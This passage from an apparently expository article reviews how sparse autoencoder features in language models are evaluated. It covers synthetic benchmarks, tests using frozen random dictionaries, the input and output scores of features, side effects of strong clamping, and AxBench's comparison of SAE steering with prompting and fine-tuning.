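Real concepts also tend to occur together, unlike the features in this test. *SynthSAEBench* (2026), a benchmark by Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, is more realistic in this respect. It has 16,384 true features in 768 dimensions, and many of the features belong to families of general and specific concepts. Korznikov and colleagues ran the same four designs on it. With 20 active features, the average similarity between a true feature and its closest match was 0.64 for TopK and between 0.31 and 0.44 for the others. With 100 active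 features, it rose to 0.83 for TopK and to at most 0.50 for the others. The SAEs explained between 77% and 95% of the variance.

### Partly random dictionaries

For real models, Korznikov and colleagues asked whether the usual tests can tell a properly trained SAE from one that was prevented from learning properly. They trained three handicapped versions:

- In the *frozen decoder* version, every feature's direction stays at a random starting value, and only the encoder learns.
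- In the *frozen encoder* version, the direction to which each feature responds stays random, and the SAE learns only its activation thresholds and decoder.
- In the *soft-frozen decoder* version, each feature's direction can move, but it must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting value.

The table shows results for BatchTopK SAEs at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. The probes measure how well one feature or five can be used to detect a concept, such as a profession or a programming language. The editing test changes one fact in the model, such as which country Paris is in, and checks whether other facts about Paris stay the same.

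| Version | Explained variance | Probe on one feature | Probe on five features | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

GPT-4o-mini wrote a label for each of 200 random features, then used it to predict which of 100 passages would activate the feature. Its accuracy averaged 0.90 for the fully trained SAE and nearly as much, 0.88, for the soft-frozen one. The SAEs with restricted training also had features with plausible labels, such as "words expressing kindness and positive traits of individuals".

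Korznikov and colleagues conclude that passing these tests does not show that an SAE has found meaningful features. That seems right, but they go too far when they say in their summary that the handicapped versions "match" the trained ones. The summary uses the best handicapped version for each test, which is the frozen decoder for probing and the soft-frozen decoder for editing. No single version matches the trained SAE on every test. Across two models and three layers, the trained SAEs were significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on the one-feature probe and in 20 of 30 on editing.

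The soft-frozen version also has plenty of room to learn, so it is less random than it sounds. A direction that keeps a similarity of 0.8 with its starting value can still reach a similarity of 0.6 with another direction that training pushes it toward, since √(1 − 0.8²) = 0.6. By comparison, two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of only about 0.02.

Both versions with a restricted decoder can also learn freely *when* each feature fires, which is all the label test measures. The frozen encoder is a harder test for labels. Only about 30% of its features had a label accuracy above 0.7, where guessing would score 0.5. That share is still striking, given that each feature responds to a random direction.

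The editing test may be weak evidence either way. Its score is the average of two parts, one for changing the intended fact and one for leaving other facts alone. An edit that did nothing would presumably score 0 on the first and 1 on the second, for an average of 0.5. In the deeper Gemma layer and in Llama 3 8B, even the fully trained SAEs scored only 0.51 to 0.53.

Korznikov and colleagues describe their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not of SAEs themselves. They recommend training handicapped versions alongside any new design and reporting the gap between them on each test. TopK did well on synthetic data, but its handicapped versions were also competitive on real activations.

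Retraining a dictionary from a different random start would be another useful check. Korznikov and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Paulo and Belrose titled "Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features." A safety-related feature that appeared in only one of several runs would be a poor basis for a claim about the model.

### What a feature reads and what it writes

A label could perfectly describe when a feature fires but reveal little about what the feature does. The encoder uses one vector to detect whether the feature is active in the residual stream, and the decoder writes a separate vector back into it. Templeton and colleagues point out that a feature could respond consistently to something yet have no function.

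Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, compared the two sides without running any text through the model. For feature *i* and token *t*, they computed

$$\text{input score} = \mathbf{w}_i^{\mathrm{enc}} \cdot \mathbf{e}_t, \qquad \text{output score} = \mathrm{Norm}(\mathbf{w}_i^{\mathrm{dec}}) \cdot \mathbf{u}_t$$

Here $\mathbf{e}_t$ is the model's initial vector for the token, $\mathbf{u}_t$ is the vector the model uses to compute the token's logit, and Norm is the rescaling it applies before computing the logit. A high input score means that the token tends to activate the feature, while a high output score means that the feature makes the token more likely to come next.

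They then looked for features whose highest-scoring tokens form a tight group, such as "perfect", "flawless" and "perfection". About a quarter of the features in two Gemma 2 models had such a group among their output tokens. In Llama 3.1 8B, features in the early layers often had a clear group of input tokens but almost never a clear group of output tokens. In the last layer, more than half had a clear group of output tokens.

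Liu and Deng checked whether the output scores were meaningful by removing single features at their natural strength. In 88% to 100% of pairs, depending on the model and layer, removing a feature that had passed changed the logit of its top token more than removing a comparison feature did. The typical change was between 0.8 and 7.1 for features that had passed and between 0.02 and 0.13 for comparison features.

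The one-quarter figure depends on thresholds the researchers chose, and the test is strict enough that a sycophancy feature could have a real effect spread over hundreds of words and still fail. But in the Gemma models, features in the middle layers passed least often, which is also where Templeton and colleagues looked in Sonnet. Liu and Deng show that middle-layer features are more involved in attention, where they can change which earlier tokens the next layer attends to. Ordinary labels don't describe this kind of effect.

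*SAEExplainer* (2026) describes one solution, which is to give each label an input score and an output score. For the input score, a language model writes passages that should and should not activate the feature according to its label, and the researchers check whether the feature activates as predicted. For the output score, they steer the model with the feature and with two random features, and a judge uses the label to identify which text came from the labeled feature. Few of the safety-related labels have been through both tests.

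Templeton and colleagues listed as a possible flaw in their own work that what activates a feature might not match what the feature does, though they had seen no evidence of this. In later experiments on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic found something close to such a mismatch when turning up a feature for unsafe code made the model refuse to take risks.

### What a strong clamp does to the model

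Templeton and colleagues usually had to clamp features to values above their observed maximum to get interesting results, which puts the model in a state it would not reach by itself.

The most obvious is the size of the push. Models such as Gemma and Llama rescale the residual stream to a standard size before each layer reads it, so making one part much larger makes everything else smaller. Suppose that an activation vector has a length of 10, and a feature that is at right angles to it has a maximum of 2:

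| Clamp | Length of the push | New length of the vector | Size of everything else after rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 × maximum | 2 | 10.2 | 98% |
| 5 × maximum | 10 | 14.1 | 71% |
| 10 × maximum | 20 | 22.4 | 45% |
| 100 × maximum | 200 | 200.2 | 5% |

When a feature is clamped to ten times its maximum, later layers receive less than half the usual signal about the user's question, and at a hundred times they receive hardly anything except the clamped feature. This may be why Sonnet repeated a single token when its features were clamped that far.

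The second reason is that a clamp raises one feature without the others that usually activate with it. A passage containing a scam email would also activate features for money, urgency and letters. A stronger clamp may make up for their absence, but the later layers still receive a combination of features that never occurred in training.

Finally, the clamp applies at every token, so a feature that would normally fire on a few words of a conversation is active on all of them, including punctuation. Even a clamp at the observed maximum is therefore unnatural.

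These results are still meaningful. If steering along the "scam email" direction produces a scam email, that direction must affect later layers in a way related to scams. But some of the model's behavior under a strong clamp may result from damage, as when clamping a refusal feature made Phi-3 Mini worse at arithmetic.

Steering a model often weakens its other abilities. In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) list four earlier studies that found a trade-off between controlling a model and preserving its abilities, both for SAEs and for several other steering methods. One was a 2024 case study by Durmus and colleagues at Anthropic, who used features to try to reduce social biases. Exceptions include a study in which SAE features stopped a model from writing regular expressions (a notation for text patterns) in its code and balanced control with preserving abilities as well as any method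 tested.

### From two examples to 144

A feature can have real effects and still work less well than a simpler method. In the Sonnet experiments, SAE features beat one such method, the difference between average activations on positive and negative examples, in five of seven cases. Those five included self-improving AI and making methamphetamine.

Templeton and colleagues tried to give the simpler method a fair test. They chose negative examples that differed from the positive ones mainly in the concept of interest, and used binary search to tune the steering strength to within 0.1. They also looked at the text that most strongly matched each of the method's directions, but could not work out what any of the directions represented.

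But they had only one or two examples of each kind, so the average difference also includes accidental differences between the examples, such as length and wording. These tend to cancel out as examples are added. If they are independent, the noise they add to the average typically shrinks with the square root of the number of examples, so 72 examples on each side would leave about an eighth as much noise as one.

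In AxBench, Wu and colleagues tested 500 concepts at each of four places in the chat versions of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. For each concept, they had GPT-4o-mini write 72 replies that contained it, and collected 72 ordinary replies that did not. They then compared how well SAE features and about ten other methods, including prompting and fine-tuning, detected the concept and steered the model towards it.

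The detection test included some deliberately hard cases, in which a word related to the concept appeared in a different sense. For steering, the model answered ordinary requests while a method tried to make it bring in the concept. A judge scored each reply 0, 1 or 2 for how well it included the concept (*C*), how well it followed the request (*I*) and how fluent it was (*F*). The overall score was the harmonic mean:

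$$S = \frac{3}{\dfrac{1}{C} + \dfrac{1}{I} + \dfrac{1}{F}}$$

A reply with scores of 2, 2 and 1 gets 1.5, but a reply that scores 0 on any part gets 0 overall. A model that constantly talks about the Golden Gate Bridge and never answers the question scores 0. Wu and colleagues used half of the requests to choose the best steering strength for each method and the other half to test it. The Sonnet experiments had neither safeguard.

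Prompting was the best way to steer, followed by fine-tuning. The difference between averages was best for detection. SAE features were not competitive at either task, and the difference between averages also beat them at steering. The sycophancy experiments on Llama 3, which used 50 examples of each kind, had a similar result.

Which method works better depends largely on how many examples are available. A ready-made feature may well be better with one or two, but the simpler method usually works better with 50 or more, which a language model can now write for a few cents. A dictionary does have the advantage that it needs to be trained only once. It then supplies millions of directions, each of which takes only a prompt or two to find.

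Peng and colleagues suggest that SAEs do poorly at detection because an SAE's reconstruction cannot contain more information than the original activations, and usually contains less, so a detector that uses the originals has an advantage. They suggest that prompting steers well because companies train chat models to follow instructions, and "mention the Golden Gate Bridge" is an easy instruction. Prompting's advantage might disappear in the cases that matter most for safety, such as steering a model to be honest when it has a reason not to be, which AxBench did not test.

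### Choosing features by what they change

AxBench took its concepts from the existing labels of SAE features. Those labels came from the text that activates each feature, so a feature could score poorly for failing to produce a concept it was never able to produce. The scores therefore depend on the labels as well as the SAEs.

*Steering LLMs?* (2026), a direct reply to AxBench, kept the same SAEs but labelled their features with a different method. Steering with the relabelled features did about as well as AxBench's LoRA baseline, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights, and far better than Wu and colleagues had reported for SAEs. Since prompting beat fine-tuning in AxBench, it presumably still beats the relabelled features. *Steering LLMs?* concludes that SAEs live up to their original promise only "to an extent".

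Peng and colleagues also mention increasingly positive results for SAEs on known concepts, including those of Arad and colleagues (2025), especially after accounting for cost. OpenAI had already chosen features by their effects when it searched for the causes of emergent misalignment.

Better labels for steering do not keep features from missing cases of the behavior they are meant to detect. A feature chosen because it reliably makes a model flatter people may still be inactive during most of the flattery the model produces. Someone who wants to both detect and control a behavior has to test for each, and may end up using two different features.
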